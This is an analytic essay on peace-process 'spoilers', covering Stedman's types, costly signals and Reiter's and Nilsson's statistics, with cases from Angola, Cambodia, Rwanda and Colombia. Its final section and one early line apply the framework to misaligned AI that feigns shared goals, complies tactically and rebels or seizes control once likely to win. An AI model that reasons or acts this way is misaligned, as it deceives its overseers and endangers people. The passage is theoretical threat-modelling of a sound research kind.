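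Violence by a party outside the agreement is just as ambiguous, because the party may be trying to force its way into the talks or to destroy them. Its leader may also have little control over its fighters. In Rwanda, American officials saw no split between Habyarimana and the extremists, so they assumed that if he was persuaded to join the peace, he would bring his followers with him.

An inside spoiler with total aims is especially hard to spot because it complies just enough to look sincere. Its enemy would stop disarming if it did nothing, but keeping all its promises would leave it without an army to seize power. So it takes steps that barely weaken it militarily, such as sending delegates to meetings, and stalls on its other promises. An AI system with hidden aims would have a similar reason to comply.

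The Khmer Rouge behaved like this in the first months after the Paris accords. Khieu Samphan cooperated with the UN on humanitarian work, and the group let a few military observers into its territory but restricted them so much that they could see little. It also had real grievances. After the riot against Samphan in Phnom Penh, it asked for 1,000 peacekeepers to secure the city. Sihanouk then proposed a coalition with the government that would have isolated the Khmer Rouge, contrary to the accords.

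Some experts concluded that the Khmer Rouge was willing to comply but afraid to, others that it had a moderate wing that wanted peace, and others that its commitment had always been tactical. Interviews with its leaders and ordinary soldiers supported the third view, suggesting that the party backed the peace process only as long as it expected to return to power. Its enemies had threatened it, but that doesn't rule out its having total aims.

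Diagnosis is even harder when two parties are cheating, because each can blame the other. The Khmer Rouge and the Phnom Penh government both said that keeping their promises would leave them exposed. Stedman calls such parties "mimetic" spoilers. He warns that because this excuse is reasonable and often true, mediators tend to accept it even when a party is using it to hide a plan to wreck the agreement.

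### Why custodians misread the evidence

Stedman also blames what he calls "organizational blinders", which are habits and interests that lead custodians to misjudge a spoiler. He identifies five.

Prior ties to a spoiler can lead outsiders to misjudge its type. The United States had armed Savimbi for years, and officials who knew him could not bring themselves to blame him. When he returned to war in 1992, American diplomats in Angola thought he wanted complete power and recommended an ultimatum backed by a threat of force, but Washington decided that he only wanted a better deal.

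The UN's doctrine can have a similar effect even when its representatives have no friendship with a party. They assume that parties sign agreements in good faith, so they tend to play down violations. They also fear that naming a culprit will make them look partial. UN headquarters even objected to the radio station that its mission in Cambodia used to counter Khmer Rouge propaganda, because it worried the station might endanger the mission's neutrality.

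Custodians may also fix on a single goal, which Stedman calls a "Holy Grail". In Cambodia that goal was the election. Focusing on it was a sensible response to the Khmer Rouge's obstruction, but it also led the UN to overlook the government's violence during the campaign.

An organisation's own interests also affect how it judges a spoiler, since recognising one as dangerous may oblige it to take action it would rather avoid. When UN headquarters received the informer's warning from Rwanda, it was wary of another Somalia and approved only the limited response it thought member states would support.

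Finally, mediators have a stake in keeping their role. They have spent months or years on an agreement, and if one party never meant to keep it, they may have nothing left to mediate. In Angola, negotiators who had worked hard for the Bicesse Accords could not believe that a signatory was rejecting compromise outright.

Stedman identified these errors by looking back at cases whose outcomes he knew. Some of them also occurred in his successful cases, so they can't explain failure by themselves. But the outsiders in Angola and Rwanda had been warned. A senior aide to Savimbi had defected and told the United States about a plan to take the country in a quick offensive, and the informer in Rwanda had told the UN about the militias. Defectors can lie or exaggerate, though, and Stedman does not count how many warnings proved false.

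### What would separate the types

Promises are poor evidence because every type of spoiler can make them. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), contrast such "cheap talk" with costly signals, which are actions a party would be reluctant to take if it were bluffing. They use the idea to explain how terrorists prove their resolve, but it also applies to a party that wants to prove it is sincere about peace. The most useful signals are steps that would weaken a party planning to return to war, such as handing over heavy weapons or letting outsiders inspect hidden bases.

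As a hypothetical example, suppose a custodian thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a party is a total spoiler and a 60 percent chance that it is a limited one. If both types are equally likely to open a party office, seeing the party open one doesn't change that estimate. But suppose 60 percent of limited spoilers would hand over their heavy weapons when asked, compared with 10 percent of total spoilers. If the party hands them over, the chance that it is a total spoiler falls to 10 percent. If it refuses, the chance rises only to 60 percent, because many limited spoilers would also refuse, out of fear.

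Protection can make this test more informative because it takes away the most innocent explanation for refusing, which is fear of attack after disarming. If peacekeepers guard the party's camps, perhaps 90 percent of limited spoilers would hand over the weapons. A refusal would then raise the chance that the party is a total spoiler to about 86 percent. The custodian still has to check what it receives, since a party can surrender old weapons and hide the good ones.

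Outsiders can also meet a demand and see how the party responds. In July 1992, Akashi wrote to Boutros-Ghali that the Khmer Rouge had rejected the UN's efforts to address its concerns. He concluded that the group was trying to gain through the peace process what it had not won by fighting or negotiating.

But this test can mislead. RENAMO kept stalling after the peacekeepers arrived, yet it later took its seats in parliament. If a party still refuses after others meet its demand, it probably had other reasons too, but it may still be a limited spoiler that has learned that making demands works. A custodian learns most by granting something that eases the party's fear without making it much stronger, such as guards for its offices.

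Stedman suggests that a threat to withdraw peacekeepers can also test a party's motives, since a party that wants the agreement to succeed should act quickly to save it. He thinks the UN's threat showed that Habyarimana was a limited spoiler who preferred peace. The evidence is weak, because Habyarimana only made a promise and was killed the same night. A total spoiler who was gaining from the peace process might have made the same promise to keep the process going.

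The threat therefore shows whether a party wants the peacekeepers to stay, not whether it will share power. It is also dangerous, because it can embolden a spoiler that wants the peacekeepers gone, as Stedman thinks it did in Rwanda.

### Spoilers who exploit the doubt

The parties to an agreement have to judge one another too, and extremists can take advantage of their uncertainty. Kydd and Walter's *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) uses game theory to analyze when extremist violence derails a peace process. In the model, a government is making peace with moderates on the other side but doesn't know whether they intend to keep the agreement. If extremists from the moderates' own side then attack, the government has to decide whether the moderates could not stop the attack or chose not to.

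The attack does the most damage when the government believes the moderates are strong. Suppose it thinks they are 70 percent likely to be sincere. If they are strong, an attack might have a 20 percent chance of getting through when they try to stop it and 80 percent when they don't. After one gets through, the government should think they are only about 37 percent likely to be sincere. But if the moderates are so weak that an attack has a 70 percent chance of getting through even when they try to stop it, the same attack should lower the government's estimate of their sincerity only from 70 to about 67 percent.

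Kydd and Walter discuss this finding in relation to the Israeli-Palestinian peace process, in which the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat negotiated with Israel while Hamas, an Islamist movement opposed to the agreements, attacked Israelis. The table lists the main waves of attacks.

| Hamas attacks | How Israelis saw Arafat's position | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 1993, after the first Oslo accord | He did not yet control the areas where Hamas operated, and 75 percent of Israelis had expected the accord to increase violence | Both sides kept carrying out the accord |
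| April 1994, before the Cairo agreement | Only 35 percent thought his organisation could control terrorism, even after it took over Gaza and Jericho | They signed the agreement in May |
| October 1994, before the treaty between Israel and Jordan | His police were few and badly equipped, and his support was falling | Israel and Jordan signed the treaty |
| From February 1996, after the Palestinian election | He had won 88 percent of the vote and looked able to act against Hamas | Support for the peace process fell, and Israel's Labor government lost the May election |
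| July to October 1998, before the Wye agreement | He was making more visible efforts to stop attacks | They signed the agreement |
| December 2000 to February 2001, before Israel's election | Polls found that Israelis thought he was in control | The hardliner Ariel Sharon won by a landslide |

The first four waves fit the model well. The fifth shows that attacks can fail even when moderates look fairly strong. Support for the peace process had recovered from 44 percent in August 1997 to 57 percent by October 1998. The Wye agreement also made Israeli withdrawals depend on Palestinian security measures, and gave the US Central Intelligence Agency the job of checking them. If a government can see whether the moderates are trying, it learns much less about their intentions from an attack. A custodian could do this checking.

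But six waves of attacks are too few to establish the model, and the results have other explanations. Hamas's bombs killed three Israelis in the autumn of 1993, while its 1996 campaign was its most sustained yet, so the scale of the violence might explain why public opinion changed. Palestinian anger at worsening restrictions and living standards also contributed to the uprising that began in 2000, which damaged Israelis' trust in Arafat whatever Hamas did.

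Revenge is another possible motive, since Israel had assassinated Hamas's leading bomb-maker shortly before the 1996 attacks. In data from 1991 to 1995, Palestinian violence did not generally follow Israeli violence. This is weak evidence against revenge as Hamas's motive in 1996, because the data end before the assassination and combine Hamas with Arafat's organisation.

Hamas was also quiet during the Camp David talks in July 2000, when a final agreement seemed possible. A plausible explanation is that it saw no chance of deterring Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, who had won office by promising to negotiate. But a theory that can explain both attacks and quiet before an agreement is hard to refute.

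In the model, a leader who secretly tolerates attacks has an incentive to look too weak to prevent them. Akashi, for example, was more lenient because he feared that hardliners would revolt against Hun Sen. But looking weak also hurts a leader, because the other side can expect little safety in return for its concessions. Kydd and Walter say in their later article that spoilers try to make moderates seem weak as well as untrustworthy. This suggests that a government may still trust a leader who seems weak but value the agreement less.

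### What each mistake costs

A custodian usually has to act before it is sure which type of spoiler it faces, so it needs to consider how bad each mistake would be. In an invented example that ignores greedy spoilers, inducement gains 10 if the spoiler is limited but loses 40 if it is total, because a total spoiler uses the concessions to prepare for war. The departing-train strategy loses 5 with a limited spoiler, because it leaves out a party that could have joined, and gains 5 with a total one.

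If q is the chance that the spoiler is total, inducement is worth 10 − 50q on average and the departing train is worth −5 + 10q. Inducement is therefore better only if q is below 25 percent. A custodian who is 70 percent confident that the spoiler is limited would still do better by proceeding without it.

The threshold depends on the loss from each error. Leaving out a limited spoiler loses 15 compared with inducing it, and inducing a total spoiler loses 45 compared with using the departing-train strategy. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, which is 15/60, or 0.25. The next table changes one payoff at a time.

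| Change to the example | Inducement is better if the chance of a total spoiler is below |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Inducing a total spoiler loses 100, because it leads to mass killing | 12.5% |
| Inducing a total spoiler loses only 10, because the custodian pays in instalments and can stop | 50% |
| Leaving out a limited spoiler loses 35, because it goes back to war | 50% |
| Leaving out a limited spoiler loses nothing, because it can still join later | 18% |

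Custodians can reduce the harm from a wrong diagnosis as well as try to diagnose more accurately. Ajello released RENAMO's money gradually, which limited what he would have lost if Dhlakama had been deceiving him. Akashi left the Khmer Rouge free to rejoin the peace process, which would have limited the damage if it had turned out to have a moderate wing after all.

The same payoffs can be used to calculate the value of a test. At a 40 percent chance of a total spoiler, the custodian's best option without more information is the departing train, which yields −1 on average. If the custodian first asks for the heavy weapons, and each type complies at the original odds, it can induce a party that hands them over and proceed without one that refuses. This raises the average to 2.6, a gain of 3.6. But if a test has a 10 percent chance of provoking an attack that lowers the payoff by 40, the average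 loss of 4 exceeds that gain and the test is not worth running. A threat to withdraw could easily be such a test.

Angola and Rwanda clearly show the danger of trusting the wrong party, but excessive suspicion can also be disastrous. In Mozambique, some observers doubted that RENAMO's aims were limited. If the custodians had agreed with them and shut RENAMO out, it might well have gone on fighting.

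Others could then have mistaken the renewed fighting for proof that RENAMO had wanted total power all along. A working paper that the economist Alexander Wolitzky co-wrote describes this as a spiral in which one group's actions look aggressive, and the other infers hostile intentions and responds aggressively. If a custodian trusts a total spoiler, the mistake is plain once the war resumes. But if the custodian treats a limited spoiler as total, the party's violent response may make the diagnosis look right, so this second mistake is probably more common than the historical record suggests.

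## Does a spoiler's character or its opportunity matter more?

Custodians often misjudge a spoiler's type, so perhaps they should pay less attention to it. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major made a similar argument in *The Perils of Profiling* (2006), a critique of Stedman's typology. In their view, the balance of power and the outcomes open to each party determine who spoils. Whatever its leader is like, any party may act greedily when it can gain more alone than by keeping an agreement.

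A custodian who follows Stedman's typology would look at what the leader believes and whether he would settle for less than everything. One who follows the capabilities account would find out how many soldiers the party has, who pays them, and what it could win by going back to war. This second kind of information is often easier to get, though UNITA hid weapons from the UN. But it goes out of date, since a party too weak to spoil today may find a new patron next year.

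The capabilities account is more hopeful in one way, because a custodian can rarely change a leader's character but can send troops, cut off a diamond trade or arm the other side.

Opportunity also depends on whether a party is inside or outside the agreement, a distinction that the political scientist Marie-Joëlle Zahar has emphasised. A party inside may hold ministries or receive aid, which it could lose by returning to violence. A party outside has no such benefits to lose, but it may have fewer soldiers and allies than the parties that joined.

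### How character and opportunity combine

The earlier calculation can include both character and opportunity. A party's character is the value it places on a share of the country, and its opportunity is its chance of winning a war and its losses from fighting one. Suppose each party is offered 40 percent, and its losses from fighting would be 0.1. The table shows how high its chance of winning must be for it to prefer war.

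| Party | Prefers war if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| Limited, needs 30 percent | Never |
| Square-root value | 73% |
| Linear value | 50% |
| All-or-nothing | 10% |

A party's character determines how likely victory must be before it will fight, and its opportunity determines whether victory is that likely. None of these parties fights with a 5 percent chance of winning, and all except the limited spoiler fight with an 80 percent chance. Between those extremes, a custodian needs to know both a party's character and its opportunity to predict whether it will fight.

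This also means there may be no general answer to which matters more, because it depends on how much the parties in a sample differ in character and in opportunity. If a sample included only parties with a 55 to 70 percent chance of winning, those with linear value would all fight and those with square-root value would all keep the peace, so character would seem to explain everything. If every party in the sample had linear value, opportunity would seem to explain everything.

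### Stedman's cases seen from the other side

The next table applies the capabilities argument to Stedman's five parties.

| Party and Stedman's type | What it could hope to gain by fighting | Does opportunity explain what it did? |
|---|---|---|
| RENAMO, limited | Little, since it had been unable to win the war even with about 20,000 soldiers and had lost South Africa's support | Yes, it threatened war but took its seats in parliament |
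| UNITA, greedy | A great deal, since it had an intact army and its generals expected to win | Yes, it attacked after losing the election |
| State of Cambodia, greedy | A good deal, since it controlled the police and administration and the UN rarely punished it | Yes, it used threats to win a share of power and later seized the rest |
| Khmer Rouge, total | Not much once China had stopped its aid, though it still sold gems and timber | Only partly, since it refused to disarm or take part in the election |
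| CDR, total | Uncertain, since it had armed allies but faced a rebel army that went on to win the war | Only partly, since it risked everything and lost |

Opportunity explains the behavior of limited and greedy parties well. This weakens Stedman's argument less than it seems to, because he defines a greedy spoiler as one that responds to costs and risks. He and his critics make the same prediction about UNITA.

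They disagree more about the two total spoilers, the Khmer Rouge and the CDR. A weak party should take a deal that gives it something, yet the Khmer Rouge turned down a place in Cambodian politics while it was losing its outside support. One could reply that peace offered it little, because it expected few votes and would have had to give up its army and timber trade. Rwanda's accords similarly gave the CDR no place in the new government.

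These replies are reasonable, but they make the capabilities account harder to test. If a researcher can always find an opportunity after a party has fought, no case can count against the account. To test it, the researcher would have to estimate each party's prospects in war and in peace before seeing what the party did.

Stedman's typology has the same problem, since he assigned his types after the events. The labels can also be uncertain. American diplomats in Angola thought Savimbi wanted complete power, which suggests a total spoiler, but Stedman classed him as greedy. A greedy spoiler can also start with total goals, so the two types differ in whether the party would scale back its goals under pressure.

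Savimbi returned to talks under pressure, but UNITA then used the truce to rebuild its army. Either a greedy spoiler, once the pressure on it eased, or a total spoiler that had signed as a tactic would have done the same. If the two types are still hard to tell apart when the whole history is known, a mediator in 1992 had little chance of choosing the right one.

A fairer test would have several researchers assign types separately, using only the evidence available when each agreement was signed. The typology would pass if they mostly agreed and their labels predicted who went back to war. Stedman's study could not run this test because it had only five parties to divide among three types.

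All five parties he studied were spoilers, so his study also can't show what distinguishes spoilers from parties that kept their word. Many other leaders may have seen the world in all-or-nothing terms but never had a chance to act on it. They would be evidence for the capabilities account, but his sample would not include them.

Stedman described his study as "a first step" in its abstract. He also sometimes acknowledged the role of opportunity, as when he wrote that inducement might have worked on Savimbi if UNITA had been weak. In *Evaluation Issues in Peace Implementation* (2002), he and George Downs listed easily sold natural resources and hostile neighbouring states, as well as spoilers, among the things that make an agreement hard to carry out.

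He also has a good argument against a pure capabilities account. The parties that kept their compromises in El Salvador, Namibia and South Africa presumably had some later chances to cheat, and a theory based only on opportunity has to explain why they didn't take them.

### Who gets called a spoiler?

Other critics object to the word itself. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* summarises an article by Edward Newman and Oliver Richmond, who apply the term to groups that try to hinder, delay or undermine a settlement, and to the tactics they use. Their means and motives can vary, and they may be governments or diasporas as well as rebels. Under this definition, a community abroad that pays for a campaign against an agreement could be a spoiler even if it took no part in the fighting.

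The wider definition covers some behaviour that Stedman's misses. A government can wreck an agreement without violence, by never passing the laws it promised or by holding back the money for disarmament. Rebels more often need violence to get attention, so a definition that requires it may make them look like the main problem.

But the wider definition also covers much ordinary politics. A party that asks a court to strike down part of an agreement is trying to hinder it, and so is a newspaper that campaigns for a "no" vote in a referendum. A custodian that treated them as spoilers would be punishing people for opposing an agreement peacefully, which is what peace processes are usually meant to teach armed groups to do. It therefore seems better to keep Stedman's requirement of violence and record obstruction by governments separately.

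Newman and Richmond also argue that an imposed or badly designed peace process can encourage spoiling. This shifts some of the blame to the designers. For example, calling Savimbi a spoiler is accurate, but it can distract from how the Bicesse Accords set up a winner-takes-all election between two armed parties.

The label "spoiler" is useful to anyone who wants to discredit an opponent. Critics have called Stedman's definition narrow and pejorative, according to an essay on E-International Relations, a website for students of world politics. A government that calls rebels total spoilers is claiming that it need not negotiate with them, while a foreign patron can protect the same group by calling its demands limited. Both have an incentive to misrepresent the group's type. The capabilities account has a practical advantage here because, although governments also lie about the size of armies,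 outsiders can check those claims more easily than claims about what somebody wants.

### How common is spoiling?

*Fighting Over Peace* (2016), by the political scientist Andrew Reiter, uses statistics to compare peace agreements that met with spoiling and those that did not. In the chapter *Where Spoiling Occurs*, Reiter reports spoiling after 65 of 301 agreements, or about 22 percent. He also reports it in 46 of 138 peace processes, or a third, where a process may include several agreements. Most agreements therefore had no spoilers by his measure, unlike those in Rwanda and Angola.

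Reiter sorts spoiling by its purpose. Termination spoiling aims to end an agreement, and modification spoiling aims to change its terms or how the parties carry it out. In his chapter *Who Spoils and Why* (Reiter 2016), he reports that the two are equally common. He also finds spoiling by states, armies, paramilitaries and other domestic opponents, as well as by rebels.

Termination spoiling is mainly a tactic of weak parties. Parties outside the agreement are more likely to use it, especially when the agreement is comprehensive and the country has few resources that an armed group could loot. The best predictors of modification spoiling are a comprehensive agreement, a war over control of the central government, and a relatively open political system. Reiter attributes this to the stakes, since an agreement does most to determine who will hold power in these situations.

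The results on modification spoiling support the emphasis on opportunity, since they concern what a party could win rather than its leader's character. The results on termination spoiling are harder to reconcile with that emphasis. If parties spoil when they are strong enough to gain alone, weak parties should spoil least. Lootable resources should also make spoiling more likely, as they seem to have done in Angola.

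Perhaps strong parties rarely need to destroy an agreement because negotiators give them terms they like. A weak party that the negotiators ignored may have no other way to be heard. This explanation still relies on opportunity, but it defines opportunity by the party's position outside the agreement rather than its military strength, which is closer to Zahar's emphasis.

An attempt to wreck an agreement is also poor evidence that a group has total aims. A small group might attack a settlement because it received no seats, and stop when it got a few. Reiter's categories have the same weakness as Stedman's types, because both require someone to judge what each attack was for.

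Reiter concludes that spoiling is a bargaining tool that parties use when other methods of opposing an agreement have failed. In *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers*, a review of Reiter's book, Nascimento (2018) explains that Reiter thinks spoiling seriously threatens an agreement only in some circumstances and can even strengthen peace in the long run. For instance, a powerful group left out of the talks might force the signatories to reopen the terms, and the new agreement could last longer because that group would now have something to lose. A custodian should be careful with this finding, because rewarding the attack might also teach other groups to try the same.

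### Does peace need every armed group?

Many scholars have advised mediators to include every armed group in an agreement, arguing that those left out will wreck it for the rest. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, tested this advice on 82 peace agreements reached from 1989 to 2003 in 40 internal conflicts, and followed the parties until the end of 2004. She counted peace as broken in any year when fighting between the government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people.

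She argues that leaders look ahead. When a government and one rebel group sign an agreement, they know that another group is still fighting and have presumably taken this into account. The other group's later attacks should therefore neither surprise the signatories nor change their minds.

She reports her results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means the risk of renewed fighting is twice as high when a factor is present, and 0.5 means it is half as high. The table gives some of her results for whole agreements.

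| Factor | Fighting between signatories | Fighting involving any party to the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement left out at least one rebel group | 0.75, not significant | 1.84 |
| The agreement included power-sharing | 0.51, significant only at the 10 percent level | 0.52 |
| The conflict had killed more than 1,000 people in a year | 2.43 | 1.68 |
| UN peacekeepers were present | 0.84, not significant | 0.63, not significant |

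Leaving out a group raised the overall risk of fighting by 84 percent, but she found no sign that it made the signatories more likely to fight each other. Individual rebel groups that had not signed were twice as likely to be fighting as those that had. She estimates that a group that signed could expect about eight years of peace, compared with two for one that did not.

Several cases fit this pattern. The Philippine government and the Moro National Liberation Front signed an agreement in 1996 and kept the peace while other Islamist and separatist groups fought on. In Burundi, three of the rebel groups that signed the 2000 agreement did not return to war, although two others were still fighting.

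The result is encouraging for the departing-train strategy, which requires the remaining parties to keep an agreement while the spoiler attacks it. Her test of whether signatories return to war when excluded groups are fighting found no significant effect, with a hazard ratio of 1.05. But a rough 95 percent confidence interval, calculated here from her published figures, runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. The excluded groups' attacks could therefore more than double the risk, and a study of this size might miss it.

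Nilsson also acknowledges that the 84 percent increase is no longer significant if she controls for the number of parties differently. She notes that because she treats all warring parties as potential spoilers, she does not separate an attack meant to destroy an agreement from one that is only part of a continuing war.

Her comparison of groups that signed and groups that did not also doesn't settle whether character or opportunity matters more. Signing may change a group's incentives by giving it an amnesty or a share of power, or the groups that sign may be the ones that already wanted to stop fighting. She notes that an underlying factor that explained both signing and keeping the peace would distort the comparison. Either a party's character or its military weakness could be such a factor.

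The power-sharing result is ambiguous in the same way. Agreements with power-sharing had about half the risk of renewed fighting, which suggests that better terms can keep parties from spoiling. But parties willing to share power may be the ones most willing to write power-sharing into an agreement.

### Opportunity changes during a peace process

Opportunity can affect spoiling differently at different stages of a peace process. *Spoiling the Peace or Seeking the Spoils?* (Findley 2007) divides the process into three stages: the decision to negotiate, the agreement and its implementation. A group can spoil at any stage, and its capabilities and opportunities may have changed since the previous one. Findley built a computer simulation in which many groups make choices at each stage, then tested its predictions on civil wars from 1945 to 1999. He found spoiling throughout the process, often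 with motives and effects that differed by stage.

In a later article, *Bargaining and the Interdependent Stages of Civil War Resolution*, Findley (2013) found that a stalemate or a larger number of warring parties can encourage early cooperation but make lasting cooperation harder. One plausible reason is that a stalemate makes both sides tired enough to talk but leaves both with armies large enough to resume the war.

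The same balance of power can bring a party to the table and later tempt it to leave, so a single measure of strength can't easily replace Stedman's types. A mediator would have to assess what the party could gain at the current stage, and again after the signing.

### Where the accounts disagree

In many situations the two accounts lead to the same forecast. The table lists some where they don't.

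| Situation | If character matters more | If opportunity matters more |
|---|---|---|
| A party becomes much weaker | A total spoiler keeps fighting or signs only as a tactic | It settles, and keeps the agreement while it is weak |
| A party becomes much stronger | A limited spoiler whose demands have been met keeps the agreement | It asks for more or goes back to war |
| Two parties have similar strength and similar offers | They may behave very differently | They behave in much the same way |
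| A new leader takes over with the same army and money | The party may change type | Little changes |

Going by the first two rows, UNITA became less willing to settle as it grew stronger between 1975 and the 1990s, which suggests that opportunity matters more than character. Savimbi led it throughout, so a change of leader can't explain the reversal.

The Khmer Rouge is evidence on the other side, at least while Pol Pot led it. The fourth row is hard to test because a party's leader rarely changes while everything else stays the same. The third row is probably the most useful because it calls for comparing groups that face the same agreement, and Colombia comes close to providing such a comparison.

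### Colombia since 2016

Colombia had reached a partial peace before. In 1991 the government signed an agreement with the EPL, a rebel group, and fighting between them stayed below Nilsson's threshold until 2004. Two larger groups, the FARC and the ELN, did not sign and kept fighting.

The FARC signed its own agreement with the government in November 2016. About 7,000 FARC fighters handed their weapons to the UN the next year, and the group's new political party received ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms. But one FARC unit, the First Front, had announced before the signing that it would not disarm. In August 2019 Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiating team, released a video announcing his return to arms. He accused the state of betraying the agreement.

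Opportunity explains part of this. The First Front operated in a region where coca, the raw material of cocaine, was grown, so it could fund a war without the rest of the FARC. Other armed groups, including the ELN, moved into areas the FARC had left. The agreement weakened one rebel group and improved its rivals' prospects, a side effect that a custodian could plan for.

But many FARC commanders had access to the same trade, and most of them disarmed. Those who refused must have differed in some other way, perhaps in character or in local conditions, such as how well the army controlled a particular valley. It is hard to say which without comparing the units in detail.

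Márquez is a harder case for the capabilities account. He had less military strength in 2019 than the FARC had in 2016, and he gave up a guaranteed seat in the Senate, so the moment was not a favourable one to fight. A total spoiler might have fought anyway, but so might a limited spoiler who feared that the agreement would not protect him. Márquez could have come to fear this because the police had arrested his colleague Jesús Santrich on an American drug charge in 2018, and killers had murdered more than a hundred former FARC members by the time of the video.

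The ELN has negotiated with several governments without making peace. President Iván Duque ended talks after the ELN bombed a police academy in Bogotá in January 2019, killing more than 20 people. His successor, Gustavo Petro, reopened them in 2022 and agreed to a ceasefire the following year. In January 2025 the ELN attacked a group of FARC dissidents in Catatumbo, a coca-growing region on the Venezuelan border. More than 50,000 people fled, and Petro suspended the talks.

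The attack fits the capabilities account fairly well, since the ELN had a refuge across the border and a profitable territory to win. The group's place in Stedman's typology is less clear. Stedman's types describe how much power a party wants in a national settlement, but the ELN had no realistic chance of taking over the Colombian state, and in Catatumbo it was fighting another armed group for control of a region. An armed group that mainly wants to keep the state out of its territory has a limited goal, but one that a government can hardly grant.

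## Which type would an AI holdout with unbounded aims resemble?

An AI system that always wanted more resources would usually behave like a greedy spoiler, not a total one. It would accept a share of the wealth that advanced AI creates if fighting for the rest were risky enough. But "unbounded" can also mean that a system values only getting everything, or that it wants to dominate others. A system with either aim might reject every share on offer.

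### Three meanings of "unbounded"

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes an AI that always wants to make more paperclips. If it values each extra paperclip as much as the last, it is risk-neutral, and the earlier calculation applies. With an even chance of winning and a cost of fighting of 0.1, it accepts 40 percent of the total and, like a greedy spoiler, asks for more as it becomes stronger.

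If the AI holdout is nearly certain to win, it demands about 90 percent. Its opponents might then wrongly conclude that it aims for everything and will accept nothing less, when it would settle for about half if they could raise its cost of fighting from 0.1 to 0.5. But they may have no way to do that to a much stronger AI, and then the mistake hardly matters.

An AI can also be easy to satisfy even if it always wants more. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI whose utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). Every extra dollar raises its utility, but the first few hundred dollars bring it close to the upper limit of 1. If the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, rebelling is worth about 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, the promise is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394.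 If the coefficient of 0.01 were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would need about $3.94 million, which is trivial compared with control of the world economy.

No payment will deter the AI from rebelling if it thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. For example, it would rebel if it were 95 percent sure of winning and 90 percent sure of payment. Confidence in victory can therefore make even this AI look like a total spoiler.

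An AI whose only goal was to stop anyone from ever building a rival might need control of every chip factory, so a partial share would be worthless to it. It resembles a total spoiler at ordinary odds, like the all-or-nothing party in the earlier calculation, though a severe enough threat might deter it.

A system that wants dominance cares whether anyone else can resist it. If half the value of victory comes from having no independent rivals, a peaceful share is worth only half as much to the system, so at even odds of winning it needs 80 percent instead of 40. If dominance makes up more than 60 percent of the value of victory, no share is enough. A mild desire for dominance therefore increases the share a greedy actor needs, while a strong one turns it into a total spoiler. Abundance does not help much, because having more to divide gives nobody more power over the others.

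| Aim | Smallest share accepted at even odds | Smallest share accepted when nearly certain to win | Type it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always more, with each unit worth the same | 40% | About 90% | Greedy, but looks total when sure of winning |
| Always more, with square-root value | 16% | About 81% | Greedy, but cheaper to satisfy |
| Everything or nothing | 100% | 100% | Total |
| Dominance, making up 70% of the value of victory | None | None | Total |

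### How much could a holdout extract?

How much a holdout can get from an agreement also depends on what the other parties want. Suppose they form a coalition against a risk-neutral AI holdout, the odds are even, and fighting would lower each side's expected payoff by 0.1. If the coalition is also risk-neutral, it needs at least 40 percent, so the holdout can get between 40 and 60 percent. If the coalition instead values a share at its square root, it needs only 16 percent, so the holdout could get as much as 84 percent.

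| Holdout's chance of winning | Least it accepts | Most a risk-neutral coalition would give | Most a coalition with square-root value would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 84% |
| 70% | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

These are limits, and the actual division would depend on how well each side bargained. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction, maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. If each side is equally likely to win a fight, it gives the holdout 50 percent against a risk-neutral coalition and 64 percent against one that values resources by the square root of its share.

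A holdout can therefore extract large concessions from a majority that values security. This complicates Drexler's argument. He expects people to prefer a safe share because extra wealth matters less to them the more they have, but the same preference weakens them against an actor that doesn't share it.

### A holdout whose power is growing

A division that both sides prefer to war may not last if the AI is becoming stronger. Suppose the AI has a 20 percent chance of winning a war now and will have a 70 percent chance in the next round. The total to be divided is worth 1 in each round, and whoever wins a war now keeps everything in both rounds.

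A risk-neutral coalition that attacks now can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.5. If it makes peace, it can get at most the whole total now and 40 percent later, or 1.4, because the AI will need 60 percent by then. The coalition therefore does better by attacking, even if the AI offers to take nothing in the first round. The AI would promise to ask for less in the second round too, but it would have no reason to keep that promise.

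Peace is possible in this example if the AI's later chance of winning is no higher than 60 percent. A coalition with square-root value would tolerate a rise to 85 percent if the AI later asked only for its minimum. Valuing security makes the coalition less likely to start a preventive war, but could leave it facing a much stronger opponent.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's and Powell's models to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He expects large shifts in power because AI capabilities improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly help to improve AI. Sudden shifts are the most dangerous, because when power changes gradually the sides can keep adjusting the terms.

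Some of the issues that humans and an AI would be most likely to bargain over would themselves shift power between them. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker and has less protection against later demands, while one that humans allow to improve itself a little becomes stronger and can ask for more. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue.

### Would a power-seeking AI keep a compromise?

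Many researchers expect a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, to treat any compromise as temporary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that such systems may prefer a world they fully control. They could pretend to share human goals during and after training to gain power later. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) summarises a similar argument, that an AI has an incentive to hide its true objective until humans can no longer interfere.

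An AI that did this would sign an agreement only as a tactic, like a total spoiler. But its aims might be only those of a greedy spoiler. It would be waiting until it was almost certain to win, when even an actor that always wants more would demand nearly everything. The argument gives good reason to doubt that an agreement would last, but it doesn't show that the AI would reject a share while it was weaker.

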